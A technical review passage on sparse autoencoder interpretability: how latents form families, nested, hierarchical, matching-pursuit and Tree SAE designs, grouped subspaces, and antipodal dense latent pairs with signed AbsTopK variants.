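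Results for Gemma 2 9B were mixed. The same setting raised the description score by 8.6 per cent, but training was incomplete and the changes in phi were inconsistent. Where the ordinary SAE had one latent for "cookies", the joint one had a latent for food and two for web browsers. The food latent had a phi of 0.74 with the ordinary latent, and one of the web latents had 0.88. Two latents that correlate this strongly with a third must also correlate with each other, by at least

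$$0.741\times0.875-\sqrt{(1-0.741^2)(1-0.875^2)}\approx0.32.$$

The food and web latents must therefore often fire on the same token, so the separation is less clean than their descriptions suggest.

Joint training also makes it harder to group latents afterwards, because it removes the shared components a meta-SAE would use to identify a family.

### Whether the families fire together

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that, even if an SAE reconstructs perfectly, latents with the same direction need not fire together. In one example, two latents have the same direction, but one fires only when a feature is weak and the other only when that feature is strong, so they never fire together. In another, two latents at right angles always fire together.

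Whether a latent fires depends on its encoder weights and on competition with other latents. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that an SAE can learn the right decoder direction for a feature while TopK almost never selects the latent. In SAEs for text embeddings, O'Neill and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of only 0.57 between a latent's encoder and decoder weights, and it was lower for latents that closely resembled another latent. Decoder directions may therefore be a particularly poor guide to when latents fire within tight families.

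Leask and colleagues found a much closer relationship between decoder cosine and firing similarity when they compared latents across two SAEs, one with 768 latents and one with 1,536. Among pairs with a cosine above 0.5, the cosine accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in how similarly the two latents fired. But latents from separate SAEs can be copies of the same feature because they do not compete, whereas members of a meta-latent's family do, and most also have much less similar decoder directions. If two latents share only the science component, each with a strength of 0.31, that component adds about 0.1 to their cosine.

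Families based on decoder directions and families based on co-firing should agree better over longer passages. Latents for Einstein and Edison respond to different words, but both could fire in an article on the history of physics. Li and colleagues counted which latents fired together within 256 tokens, and the lobes they found matched decoder directions better than chance, though only for very large groups.

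Levinson's experiment comes closest to a direct test because it changed the directions and measured the effect on firing. The fall in phi came from pairs that had fired together more often than chance predicts, which suggests that at least some latents with shared components also fired together. But the effect was small, and the penalty may have changed the dictionary in other ways.

A better test would measure how often latents in the same family of a trained meta-SAE fire together, and compare that with random groups of latents that have the same firing rates. Leask and colleagues do not report this comparison. It would need both short and long windows because, if the argument about coloured shapes is right, family members should not fire on the same token, even if they often fire in the same paragraph.

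### Opposite directions need two meta-latents

A meta-SAE cannot represent two opposite directions with one meta-latent, because a meta-latent's strength is never negative. Suppose a latent for legal text has the direction $0.8a+0.6f$ and a latent for slang has the direction $0.8b-0.6f$, where $f$ stands for formality and $a$, $b$ and $f$ are at right angles to each other. The meta-SAE needs one meta-latent for $f$ and another for $-f$. Formal and casual latents then form two separate families, and an analyst can discover that they are opposites only by comparing the directions of the two meta-latents.

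A signed version would allow negative strengths and apply the sparsity penalty to their absolute values. A single meta-latent for $f$ could then have a strength of 0.6 in the legal latent and −0.6 in the slang latent, giving one axis with a family at each end. This could reveal opponents that are far from antipodal, such as these two latents, whose cosine is only −0.36.

Negative strengths would not always indicate opposition, though. If the meta-latent for science also contained a component for laboratories, a latent for the philosophy of science might get a negative strength for laboratories to cancel that component. The evidence for an axis would be stronger if many latents had large positive strengths and many others had large negative ones.

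So far there is little evidence for such axes among decoder directions. A signed meta-latent for gender, for example, would require "king" and "queen" to differ in roughly the same direction as "man" and "woman". Li and colleagues looked for repeated differences of this kind in Gemma 2 2B, but their first search of decoder directions found mostly noise. They suspected that irrelevant features such as word length were interfering. Removing these features made the pattern much clearer in the language model's own activations.

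Two latents in the same family can also be opponents. Suvorikova and colleagues show that latents with nearly parallel directions can have opposite effects on the language model's output if the component they share doesn't affect later layers. For example, if $u$ and $v$ are at right angles and of equal length, the directions of $u+0.1v$ and $u-0.1v$ have a cosine of 0.98. If only $v$ affects the output, the two latents push it in opposite directions. A meta-SAE would put both in the family of $u$. Even a signed meta-SAE could easily miss the opposition, because $v$ makes up only 1 per cent of each direction's squared length.

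## Groups and trees built into the first layer

A second layer fitted to a finished SAE can only work with the latents it is given. If absorption has stopped the dog latent from firing on labradors, counts of joint firing cannot show that the dog and labrador latents belong together. Several research teams have therefore built the grouping into the SAE, so that it learns the latents and their families together.

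### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries of increasing size, each including all the smaller ones. Bussmann and colleagues trained one with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B. The first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activations alone, and so did the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and the full set. If $\hat x^{(m)}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the loss is

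$$\sum_{m}\lVert x-\hat x^{(m)}\rVert^2 .$$

Suppose the smallest dictionary has room for a dog latent but not a labrador latent. It can reconstruct labradors well only if the dog latent fires on them. The larger dictionaries use the same firing strengths, so a later labrador latent cannot replace the dog latent on labradors without making the smallest dictionary's reconstruction worse. Dorrell's result that strict nesting is never optimal does not apply here, because it concerns the ordinary SAE loss.

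With an average of 40 active latents per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary SAE. It needed one latent for each first letter of a word, while the ordinary SAE used three. But it explained 70 per cent of the variance instead of 72, and took about 50 per cent longer to train. It had no clear advantage on models trained only on chess or Othello, where researchers know many of the true features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also argues that nested training leaves some redundancy among latents.

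Nested training is already widely used. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes its use in Gemma Scope 2, an open collection of SAEs for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

Nesting assigns each latent to a level but doesn't identify its parent. To build an interactive tree of latents from SAEs of different sizes, Bussmann and colleagues had to find the parents afterwards. They compared the activation strengths of two latents on the tokens where the candidate child fired, and linked the latents if the similarity exceeded 0.6. Some latents had several parents, so the tree shows only each latent's strongest link to a parent.

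### Parents that switch on their children

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, assigned the children in advance. Their hierarchical SAE has a top-level dictionary, and each top-level latent has its own small SAE with 16 or 64 sublatents. The small SAE runs only when its parent is active. If $K$ is the set of active top-level latents, the reconstruction is

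$$\hat x=\sum_{j\in K}\Big(z_j d_j+U_j\,\mathrm{SAE}_j(V_jx)\Big).$$

The matrix $V_j$ reduces the activation to four or eight dimensions, and $U_j$ maps the result back. The small SAE keeps only its strongest sublatent. The design follows a finding that, in language models, the vector for "corgi" is roughly the vector for "dog" plus a second vector that distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

Muchane and colleagues trained the hierarchical SAE on a billion activations of Gemma 2 2B from Wikipedia articles in many languages. It reconstructed them better than an ordinary SAE with the same number of top-level latents. Some improvement was likely because each of the 32 active latents could add a sublatent. Its lower absorption than the ordinary SAE and its results on translated sentences are more informative. Of the eight strongest latents at the end of an English sentence, about 3.8 were also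 among the eight strongest for its French translation, compared with 3.1 for the ordinary SAE.

Only some of the families consist of a general concept and its kinds. A latent for the Bay Area has a sublatent for Stanford, which is a place within it. A latent for airports has one sublatent for American airports and another for the word "airport". The single-sublatent rule also allows only one refinement at a time, which suits describing a dog's breed but not its breed and colour together.

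### Choosing latents one at a time

Matching pursuit is an older sparse coding algorithm that picks dictionary elements one after another. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, turned it into the encoder of an SAE. It starts with the activation minus an offset, which is the first residual $r$, and repeats the steps

$$j=\arg\max_i\, d_i\cdot r,\qquad z_j\leftarrow z_j+d_j\cdot r,\qquad r\leftarrow r-(d_j\cdot r)\,d_j .$$

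*SynthSAEBench* (2026) points out that the decoder directions are also used for encoding, so there is no separate encoder to train. After each step, the residual is orthogonal to the direction just chosen, so the next latent captures a different part of the input. This should suit a hierarchy in which parents and children have orthogonal directions while siblings may overlap.

Costa, Fel and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial tree of 20 features. Eleven were parents, and three of these had three children each. Ordinary SAEs mixed the children's directions with their parents'. A Matryoshka SAE kept the levels apart but distorted the angles between siblings. Matching pursuit recovered both the levels and the angles unless the siblings were very similar.

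Most of the other results come from vision models. On four of them, including CLIP and DINOv2, matching pursuit gave better reconstructions than other SAEs with the same number of active latents. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on images of handwritten digits, the first steps tended to pick latents that looked like whole digits, and later steps added pen strokes. The order of selection therefore gives a rough hierarchy, but it doesn't show which strokes refine which digit.

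Matching pursuit did less well on a language model. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs on GPT-2 Small. Matching pursuit gave the best reconstruction, but it had more splitting and absorption than an ordinary TopK SAE, and its latents were harder to interpret. Its greedy choice of latents may be one reason. In the earlier example of dog and labrador directions at right angles, a labrador's activation matches each direction with a strength of 1, but it matches a single direction along their sum with a strength of 1.41. If the dictionary contains that direction, matching pursuit picks it first and leaves nothing for the dog latent to reconstruct.

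### Firing overlap does not prove parenthood

Researchers usually look for parents in Matryoshka and matching-pursuit SAEs by measuring firing overlap. Cao and colleagues call the basic quantity activation coverage, the share of a candidate child's firings in which the candidate parent also fires:

$$\text{coverage}(p,c)=\frac{\text{tokens on which both fire}}{\text{tokens on which } c \text{ fires}} .$$

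When the child is the rarer latent, coverage equals the overlap coefficient. A labrador latent should have coverage near 1 with a dog latent, but Cao and colleagues show that unrelated latents can also have coverage near 1.

Their first example is a latent that fired on 20 per cent of test tokens. Its decoder direction was close to the direction in which the model's activations vary most, and they found no meaning in the tokens it fired on. It still had perfect coverage of most of the rarer latents with a clear meaning, so by this test it was their parent.

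The firing rate alone does not explain this, because the dense latent would be active on only about 20 per cent of an unrelated latent's firings. The dense latent may respond to a broad class of tokens that includes those the rarer latents respond to. The SAE's design could also be responsible, because the example comes from Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE, in which a gate stops a child from firing without its assigned parent. If training had assigned the rarer latents to the dense one, the gate alone would make their coverage perfect.

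The parent in the second example fires much less often. It responds mainly to expressions of time, such as "today", "morning" and "weekdays". It had three children under the coverage measure. Two fired in more specific time contexts, including one for Monday. The third fired on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The parent was only weakly active on those words, but coverage counts any activation above zero as firing.

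This example also comes from a Tree SAE, but Cao and colleagues found a similar case in a Matryoshka SAE, which has no gate. One latent there had a coverage of 0.98 with a parent of unrelated meaning. But in a TopK SAE, all five candidate children they show for one parent were related to it. High coverage is therefore a reasonable way to find candidates, but each pair needs a further check.

Cao and colleagues tried four versions of the overlap measure. The plain on/off version found the most pairs that met their stricter definition of parenthood, even though it counts weak activations the same as strong ones. The version that used firing strengths and rescaled them did worst.

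### The reconstruction condition

Cao and colleagues' stricter definition adds a second condition, that both latents must help to represent the child's concept. They train a linear classifier to tell the tokens on which the child fires from all others. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction $w$ for the concept. With decoder directions $d_p$ and $d_c$, the score of a pair is

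$$S(p,c)=\min\big(w\cdot d_c,\;w\cdot d_p\big).$$

If the dog and labrador latents have orthogonal directions and the classifier learns their sum, both products and the score are 0.71. The time latent's direction is not very similar to the classifier for political words, so that pair scores low. The dense latent also fails, since among the dictionary's 24,576 latents, its direction ranked around 20,000th in similarity to the classifiers for its ten supposed children.

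The score cannot replace coverage. For the Monday latent, the decoder direction most similar to the classifier was its own. The second most similar belonged to a latent for prefixes such as "mono" and "poly", probably because of the letters "Mon", and the third belonged to the time latent. Direction alone would make the prefix latent a better parent than the time latent, even though it is not a more general concept that includes Monday.

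Absorption can also make a pair meet one condition and fail the other. Suppose the labrador latent has absorbed the dog direction and now points along the sum of the two. The score is still 0.71, because $w\cdot d_c$ rises to 1 and $w\cdot d_p$ stays the same. But the dog latent no longer fires on labradors, so the coverage is zero and the definition would reject the pair, even though the concepts are nested.

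Comparing decoder directions directly would miss many of these families. Among pairs with perfect coverage, the average absolute cosine between parent and child was only 0.044 in a Tree SAE and 0.060 in a TopK SAE, so a meta-SAE would find little shared structure in such pairs.

### The Tree SAE

The Tree SAE arranges latents in two or four layers and assigns each latent a parent in an earlier layer, or none. If $f_i$ is the strength that the encoder gives latent $i$, and $p$ is its parent, the gated strength is

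$$f_i^*=\begin{cases} f_i & \text{if } f_p^*>0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The gate does not restrict latents without a parent. It guarantees full coverage, and the loss is meant to enforce the reconstruction condition. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the first layer has to reconstruct the activation alone, the first two layers have to reconstruct it together, and so on. A parent therefore has to help reconstruct the activation on the tokens where its children fire.

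Cao and colleagues prove, only for the case of one parent with one child, that this loss aligns the parent with its child's concept. The loss is lowest when the parent learns that concept outright and the child adds nothing. A real parent presumably stays general because it is shared by several children.

A fixed tree would waste many latents, because a child assigned to a parent that rarely fires gets little training. The researchers therefore move inactive children during training. They add up the reconstruction loss on the tokens where each parent fires, and hand out children one at a time to the parent with the largest value of

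$$\frac{\text{accumulated loss}}{\text{children so far}+1}.$$

For example, suppose two parents have losses of 12 and 5, and there are three children to assign. The first child goes to the first parent (12 against 5), the second does too (6 against 5), and the third goes to the other parent (5 against 4). This is the D'Hondt method, which many parliaments use to allot seats to parties. Only latents that have not fired for 10 million tokens move. In a four-layer test, 8 per cent of the latents in one layer stayed inactive without reallocation, and almost none did with it. Cao and colleagues still list inactive latents as a weakness of the design.

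On GPT-2 Small, Tree SAEs had about as little splitting and absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed the activations better. To count genuine families, Cao and colleagues sampled 100 parents from each SAE and checked whether both directions in each parent-child pair were among the five most similar to the classifier's direction. Far more pairs passed in Tree SAEs, though some of their assigned pairs failed. The test somewhat favours Tree SAEs because they are trained towards the same condition, but they also did better when the researchers ignored the built-in tree and chose pairs by firing overlap.

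### Selecting a whole group

The remaining designs divide the dictionary into groups of a few directions and select or reject each group as a whole, so a feature need not be a single direction. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) compute a short list of numbers $p_k=E_kx$ for each group $k$ and keep the groups with the greatest length $\lVert p_k\rVert$. The numbers inside a selected group can be positive or negative, and no penalty pushes them individually towards zero. A penalty on each group as a whole discourages the use of unnecessary dimensions.

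Independent subspace analysis, one of the image models, also measures a group by its combined length. This has the same benefit of letting a concept with several dimensions, such as the time of year, stay in one group instead of being tiled by many latents. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, if only one group can be active at a time, the best solution for a single such feature puts it all in one group.

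On GPT-2 Small, their SAE had an absorption rate of 6.6 per cent, against 37.2 per cent for a published SAE trained on twice as much text. On Mistral 7B, the rates were 18.3 and 24.0 per cent. In a fairer comparison on GPT-2, which used the same data for every design, their SAE's rate was 4.6 per cent, against 11.4 per cent for the best ordinary SAE.

One group of six directions responded to days, months, years and seasons. Earlier researchers had found 35 latents for days, months and years in an ordinary SAE. Dalili and Mahdavi also report that it takes 14 dimensions to cover 90 per cent of the variance of these concepts in GPT-2. Six directions span at most six dimensions, so some of the information must be either in other groups or lost in the reconstruction.

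Fel and colleagues tested three designs of this kind, which they call block-sparse featurizers, only on vision models and artificial data. In an artificial mixture of curved shapes, the best single group reconstructed between 93 and 97 per cent of a shape's variance, compared with about 53 per cent for the best latent of a TopK SAE. On the vision model DINOv3, groups used about three dimensions on average, even when they could use 16.

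Grouping also shortened the description of an activation. With 32 active latents out of 32,768, identifying the active ones takes about 362 bits. If the same directions form 8,192 groups of four and eight groups are active, 89 bits are enough to identify the active groups. Larger groups need more numbers to describe the position inside each group, and the total was shortest with two to four dimensions per group. Whether that range holds for language models is an open question.

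### Opposites in each design

The designs build in different relations between latents, and none of these relations is opposition in general.

| Design | Main results from | Family | Built-in relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | Language models | Levels, broad to narrow | None between particular latents |
| Hierarchical SAE | A language model | One parent and its sublatents | Sublatents exclude each other |
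| Matching-pursuit SAE | Vision models | Order of selection | Each choice depends on the previous ones |
| Tree SAE | A language model | A tree | A child needs its parent |
| Subspace-aware SAE | Language models | A group of directions | Members are selected together |
| Block-sparse featurizer | Vision models | A group of directions | Members are selected together |

Nested training can make siblings look opposed when the language model does not represent them that way. As *HiPACE* (2026) notes, the first latent is not guaranteed to learn the parent's direction alone, because the average activation also contains a share of every child. Suppose a parent always occurs with exactly one of $n$ equally common children, and all the directions are at right angles. The best broad latent then points along the parent plus the average of the children, and each narrow latent only has to supply one child's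 difference from that average. The cosine between two narrow latents is

$$-\frac{1}{n-1}.$$

With three children, the cosine between siblings is −0.5. With two it is −1, so the two latents point in opposite directions. This may explain why *From Flat to Hierarchical* found negative cosines between siblings in the Matryoshka SAE. The Tree SAE's loss has the same form, so its siblings could also have negative cosines.

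Siblings in a Tree SAE fired together less than 3 per cent of the time on average. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that siblings cover different cases, but siblings that rarely fire would seldom fire together even if they were independent. The gate allows any number of siblings to fire at once, so the tree cannot mark two of them as opposed.

The hierarchical SAE imposes mutual exclusion on every pair of sublatents that share a parent. For example, its latent for marriage has sublatents for engagement, marriage and divorce, and the architecture treats marriage and divorce the same way it treats marriage and engagement. It also cannot represent exclusion between sublatents of different parents, or between the parents.

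Matching pursuit picks the direction with the largest positive match, not the largest absolute one, so the two ends of an axis need two latents. Once it has chosen one end, it subtracts the component along that axis from the residual, so it cannot choose the opposite end next. This subtraction also makes it less likely to choose latents with similar directions, so near-duplicates could again look like opponents. In tests on images, the dictionary as a whole contained more overlapping directions than the dictionaries of other SAEs, but the latents chosen together overlapped less.

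Groups with signed numbers come closest to representing opposition by direction, because one group can contain both ends of an axis. Formal and casual text could activate the same group with opposite signs. But the group's length is the same in both cases, so the selection step does not distinguish them. The axes inside a group are arbitrary, since rotating them leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Dalili and Mahdavi list the lack of readable coordinates as a limitation. Fel and colleagues choose axes afterwards, using the directions in which the group's output varies most.

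Even with good axes, opposite positions need not mean opposite concepts. If the seasons lie on a circle, winter is opposite summer, but spring is also opposite autumn. Opposite values also don't always point in opposite directions. In the vision model InceptionV1, Fel and colleagues found one group that covers curves of every orientation. Its output combines several patterns, and the three largest account for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance. Rotating a curve by 180 degrees reverses the first and third patterns but leaves the second unchanged. If each pattern traces a circle, the cosine between the outputs for opposite orientations is about −0.6, whereas exactly opposite directions would give −1.

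### Built-in groups or a second layer

The strongest argument for building groups into the SAE is that a second layer cannot easily repair absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on cases that a more specific latent covers. In a Matryoshka or Tree SAE, a latent for dogs is more likely to fire on labradors than it is in a standard SAE, so ordinary co-occurrence counts can show its link to the labrador latent.

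Building families into the first layer requires the researcher to choose their shape before seeing any data. A tree allows each latent only one parent, whereas a meta-SAE can place the Einstein latent in several families. Changing a built-in shape means retraining the SAE, while researchers can use a second layer to try several kinds of grouping on the same latents.

All the built-in designs also reconstruct one token at a time. Their groups can link latents that describe the same token, but the loss doesn't reward linking latents that describe different tokens, such as the quantities and ingredients in a recipe. A second layer can count which latents occur together across a sentence, a paragraph or a whole document.

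The two approaches could be combined by fitting a magnitude model or an Ising model to the latents of a Matryoshka SAE. The analyst would have to set aside the links that the first layer creates by design. For example, in a hierarchical SAE with 16 sublatents per parent, each parent has 120 pairs of sublatents that can never fire together. With about 16,000 parents, that makes roughly 2 million mutually exclusive pairs, regardless of the text.

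## Opposite directions: one signed feature split into two latents

Ordinary SAEs, like those with built-in groups, create opponents by design. Their latents cannot be negative, so a quantity that varies in two opposite directions, such as formality, usually takes two latents with opposite decoder directions. These antipodal pairs are the easiest opponents to find in an SAE, and finding them does not require a second layer.

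### Coding a signed quantity without negative numbers

Suppose a language model represents formality along one direction, with zero as neutral, and five tokens have the values in the table. A signed latent can copy the values. If latents cannot be negative and the SAE's offset is at zero, one latent can represent only the formal side, and the SAE needs a second for the casual side. A single latent could cover the whole range only if the offset moved to the lowest value, −2.

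| Token from | Formality | Signed latent | Formal latent | Casual latent | Single non-negative latent, offset −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A statute | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| A news report | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| A recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A blog post | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A text message | −2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total strength | | 8 | 5 | 3 | 12 |

The pair has a total strength of 8, the same as the signed latent, while the single non-negative latent needs 12. An L1 penalty therefore favours the pair. In general, a perfect reconstruction of values $x_i$ with offset $b$ needs a total strength of

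$$\sum_i |x_i-b|.$$

Slightly raising the offset reduces the strength needed for every token above it and increases it for every token below. The total strength is therefore smallest when the offset is at the median, with equally many tokens on each side.

Dorrell solved this one-dimensional problem exactly. The best code never needs more than two latents, even if a few tokens form a separate cluster of very high values. When the penalty is weak, one latent is enough if the quantity is at its lowest value more than half the time, so that its median is also its lowest value. Otherwise the best code has two latents with opposite directions.

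By this rule, a quantity that is rarely nonzero can still need two latents. If a quantity is zero on 98 per cent of tokens, positive on 1 per cent and negative on 1 per cent, its median is zero, with values on both sides. The best code then has two antipodal latents that each fire on 1 per cent of tokens.

Dorrell's proof assumes an L1 penalty, but many SAEs limit the number of active latents instead. A similar argument probably applies to them. If the offset is in the middle of the range, the SAE can leave tokens near the offset uncoded with little reconstruction error, whereas a single latent with a low offset would have to fire on almost every token.

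Sensory neurons have the same constraint, because a firing rate cannot fall below zero. In the retina, ON cells fire more when light gets brighter and OFF cells fire more when it gets darker. In average light, a single cell covering the whole range would have to fire at a moderate rate, but both cells in a pair can fire at a fairly low rate. Dorrell points out that the one-or-two result agrees with earlier theories of neural coding, including Karklin and Simoncelli's from 2011.

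### Dense pairs in language models

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents that fire on more than 10 per cent of tokens, which they call dense. Many researchers had suspected that these latents were a fault of SAE training. To measure how close a latent is to having an opposite, Sun and colleagues gave each latent $i$ an antipodality score,

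$$s_i=\max_{j\ne i}\ \cos(e_i,e_j)\,\cos(d_i,d_j),$$

where $e_i$ is the latent's encoder weights and $d_i$ its decoder direction. If both cosines are −0.95, the score is 0.90. The encoder largely determines when a latent fires, so a high score means that two latents respond to opposite inputs as well as adding opposite vectors. Two near-copies would also score highly, but Sun and colleagues found no such copies.

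Most dense latents, especially those that fired on more than 30 per cent of tokens, scored above 0.9. The score rose with firing rate in SAEs for GPT-2 and for two layers of Gemma 2 2B, with both TopK and JumpReLU, which sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Dorrell notes that the dense latents never fire on more than half of the tokens, as the median rule predicts, because at most half of the values can lie on either side of the median.

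To test whether SAE training creates the dense latents, Sun and colleagues removed the directions those latents span from Gemma's activations and trained a new SAE on the rest. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions spanned by the same number of ordinary latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. The activations therefore contain signals that are active on a large share of tokens, and the SAE determines only how those signals are represented.

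Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, but those they could explain fell into several types:

- Position latents follow the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. One that marked the start of paragraphs ignored line breaks that the researchers had inserted only for formatting.
- In early layers, some latents separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words such as "the" and "in".
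- In middle layers, some pairs follow the current topic of a text.
- In the last layer, some latents promote words that start with a particular letter.
- Near the output, one pair follows how uncertain the model is about the next token. Removing one latent's direction changed this uncertainty far more than removing the directions of random latents.
- One pair follows the direction in which activations vary most.

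Some of these, such as uncertainty and position, are natural signed quantities, but the axis that a pair defines may be partly arbitrary. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop abstract, reports that most dense latents have an opposite partner that never fires at the same time. Retraining the SAE from another starting point changed the individual dense latents but not the space they spanned together. If two dense quantities fill a plane, an SAE can cover it with two antipodal pairs along any two perpendicular axes, which need not match the original quantities. An antipodal pair is therefore better evidence of a dense signal than of a particular variable.

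Dorrell also states that the pairs disappear when latents can be negative, and credits Sun and colleagues with the finding. One would expect this, because a signed latent makes its opposite redundant. However, the experiments in Sun and colleagues' paper all use JumpReLU or TopK, so the evidence that the pairs disappear is weaker than the evidence that they exist. Counting antipodal pairs in signed and unsigned SAEs trained on the same activations would settle whether they disappear.

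### Keeping the largest activations of either sign

*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) proposed an SAE with signed latents. A TopK encoder keeps the $k$ largest values, while AbsTopK keeps the $k$ values furthest from zero, with their signs. If the encoder computes 4, −5, 1, 3 and −2 for five latents and $k$ is 2, TopK keeps 4 and 3, and AbsTopK keeps −5 and 4.

To illustrate, they fed a model pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they contained "man" or "woman". One latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". They then compared AbsTopK with TopK and JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error in most settings and did the least damage to the models' predictions.

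AbsTopK's results were less uniform in probing, which tests how well a few latents can identify a known concept. It beat TopK in six of eight combinations of model and layer, with an average accuracy of 0.68 against 0.66. Another test starts with a classifier trained on data in which profession and gender go together, then removes selected latents to make it rely on profession alone. AbsTopK had a clearer advantage here, scoring higher in all eight combinations and averaging 0.25 against 0.19.

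Zhu and colleagues also steered models by changing the values of latents to alter the models' behaviour. The table gives scores for layer 18 of Qwen3 4B on HarmBench, which tests safety, and MMLU, which tests general knowledge; higher is better on both. The difference in means is a supervised method that subtracts the average activation for one set of labelled examples from the average for another.

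| Method | HarmBench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 17.0 | 77.3 |
| TopK | 78.2 | 75.2 |
| AbsTopK | 81.3 | 75.9 |
| Difference in means | 80.6 | 75.8 |

AbsTopK beat TopK on both tests in all four combinations of model and layer, but it scored higher than the difference in means on HarmBench only in this combination. The methods differ by a few points at most, so the results show that signed latents are usable for steering, but not that they are much better.

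### A conflicting result

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) tested whether SAEs trained several times on the same data learn the same latents. They found that AbsTopK reconstructed real activations worse than TopK. Dictionary agreement in the table is the average cosine, ignoring sign, between matched decoder directions from two training runs.

| Data | Error, TopK | Error, AbsTopK | Dictionary agreement, TopK | Dictionary agreement, AbsTopK |
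|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, a language model | 0.166 | 0.177 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| DINOv2, a vision model | 0.217 | 0.235 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Artificial, independent directions | 0.447 | 0.318 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| Artificial, clustered directions | 0.357 | 0.303 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

AbsTopK won clearly on the artificial data, which was expected because the coefficients that generated the data were positive and negative equally often. On real activations, its error was 7 to 8 per cent higher than TopK's. It also did worse on the profession-and-gender type of test, scoring 0.33 against 0.38 on Pythia-160M, although this was one of its strengths in the earlier paper. However, its dictionaries were more stable on all four kinds of data.

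The two studies differ in several ways.

| | Zhu and colleagues | Nelson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 16 per dimension | About 5 per dimension |
| Active latents | 10 to 256, depending on the model | 40 |
| Language-model layers | Middle layers | Layer 12 of Pythia-160M |
| Training on language models | 30,000 batches of 4,096 | 512 million tokens in batches of 2,048 |

Nelson and colleagues suspect the training procedure. They trained every SAE with Gao and colleagues' recipe, which includes an extra loss to revive latents that no longer fire. A signed latent can be selected for a large positive or a large negative value, so it may be less likely to stop firing. If more latents stopped firing in the earlier study's TopK SAEs than in its AbsTopK SAEs, that could explain part of AbsTopK's advantage. The number of active latents is a less likely explanation, because forty is about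 5 per cent of Pythia-160M's dimensions and Zhu and colleagues tested both higher and lower percentages.

Any non-negative code is also a valid signed code, so with the same number of latents and the same $k$, the best signed code reconstructs at least as well as the best non-negative one. The higher error must come from an encoder or a training process that does not find the best code.

A simple encoder can easily make this mistake. Suppose an activation contains feature 1 with strength 4 and feature 3 with strength 1, and their directions are at right angles. Feature 2 is absent, but its direction has a cosine of −0.5 with that of feature 1 and is at right angles to that of feature 3. If the encoder weights equal the decoder directions, the three latents get values of 4, −2 and 1. With $k=2$, TopK correctly keeps latents 1 and 3, while AbsTopK keeps latents 1 and 2 and loses feature 3.

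Nelson and colleagues' other experiments fit this explanation. They gave a signed SAE an encoder that refines the code in five steps and a penalty that pushes the directions of latents that are active together closer to right angles. The SAE's error on Pythia-160M fell to 0.148, below that of the ordinary TopK SAE. They did not try the five-step encoder on an SAE with non-negative latents, which might have improved just as much.

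*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) tested signs with fewer other changes to the design. It took a gated SAE, which decides separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, and let each latent fire in either direction. With 16,384 latents in each SAE and about 64 active per token, signed latents raised the share of variance explained by 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points for the outputs of MLP layers in two language models. They lowered it by 0.6 to 0.8 points for attention outputs. For the residual stream, the running sum that passes from layer to layer, the difference was at most 0.2 points. Signs therefore seem to have only a small effect on reconstruction, improving it in some cases and worsening it in others.

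### Why these pairs need no second layer

An analyst can find antipodal pairs by comparing the latents' directions. An SAE with 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, and a single matrix multiplication gives all their cosines without running the model on any text. A signed first layer should prevent most antipodal pairs from forming.

A second layer fitted to firing patterns would probably find the dense pairs too, since mutual exclusion is easy to detect between latents that fire often. But this would mainly show how the SAE splits a signed number into two latents.

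The opponent units of the sound model differ from dense antipodal pairs. Clicks and harmonics are separate features that can occur at once in the same recording, so a single signed coefficient could not replace them. A dense antipodal pair can be replaced by the difference between its two latents' strengths, without losing information, as long as the latents never fire together. An analyst looking for opponents like those in the sound model could make this replacement before fitting a second layer, so that the layer does not use its units on the pairs.

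### Opposite directions without opposite meanings

Some of the pairs that Sun and colleagues found in Gemma's middle layers follow the topic of a text, and the topics are not opposites. In one text, one latent of a pair fired on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two latents fired on health care and a press conference.

To test whether the model uses these directions, Sun and colleagues pushed the activation towards one latent or the other while the model continued a text. A second language model then judged which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs with the clearest effects, it could not decide in 2 to 5 per cent of cases when the examples came from the same text, compared with 53 to 80 per cent when they came from other texts. The pairs may therefore work like a switch between two current topics, whatever they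 are, but Sun and colleagues could not rule out that each latent has a fixed but very abstract meaning.

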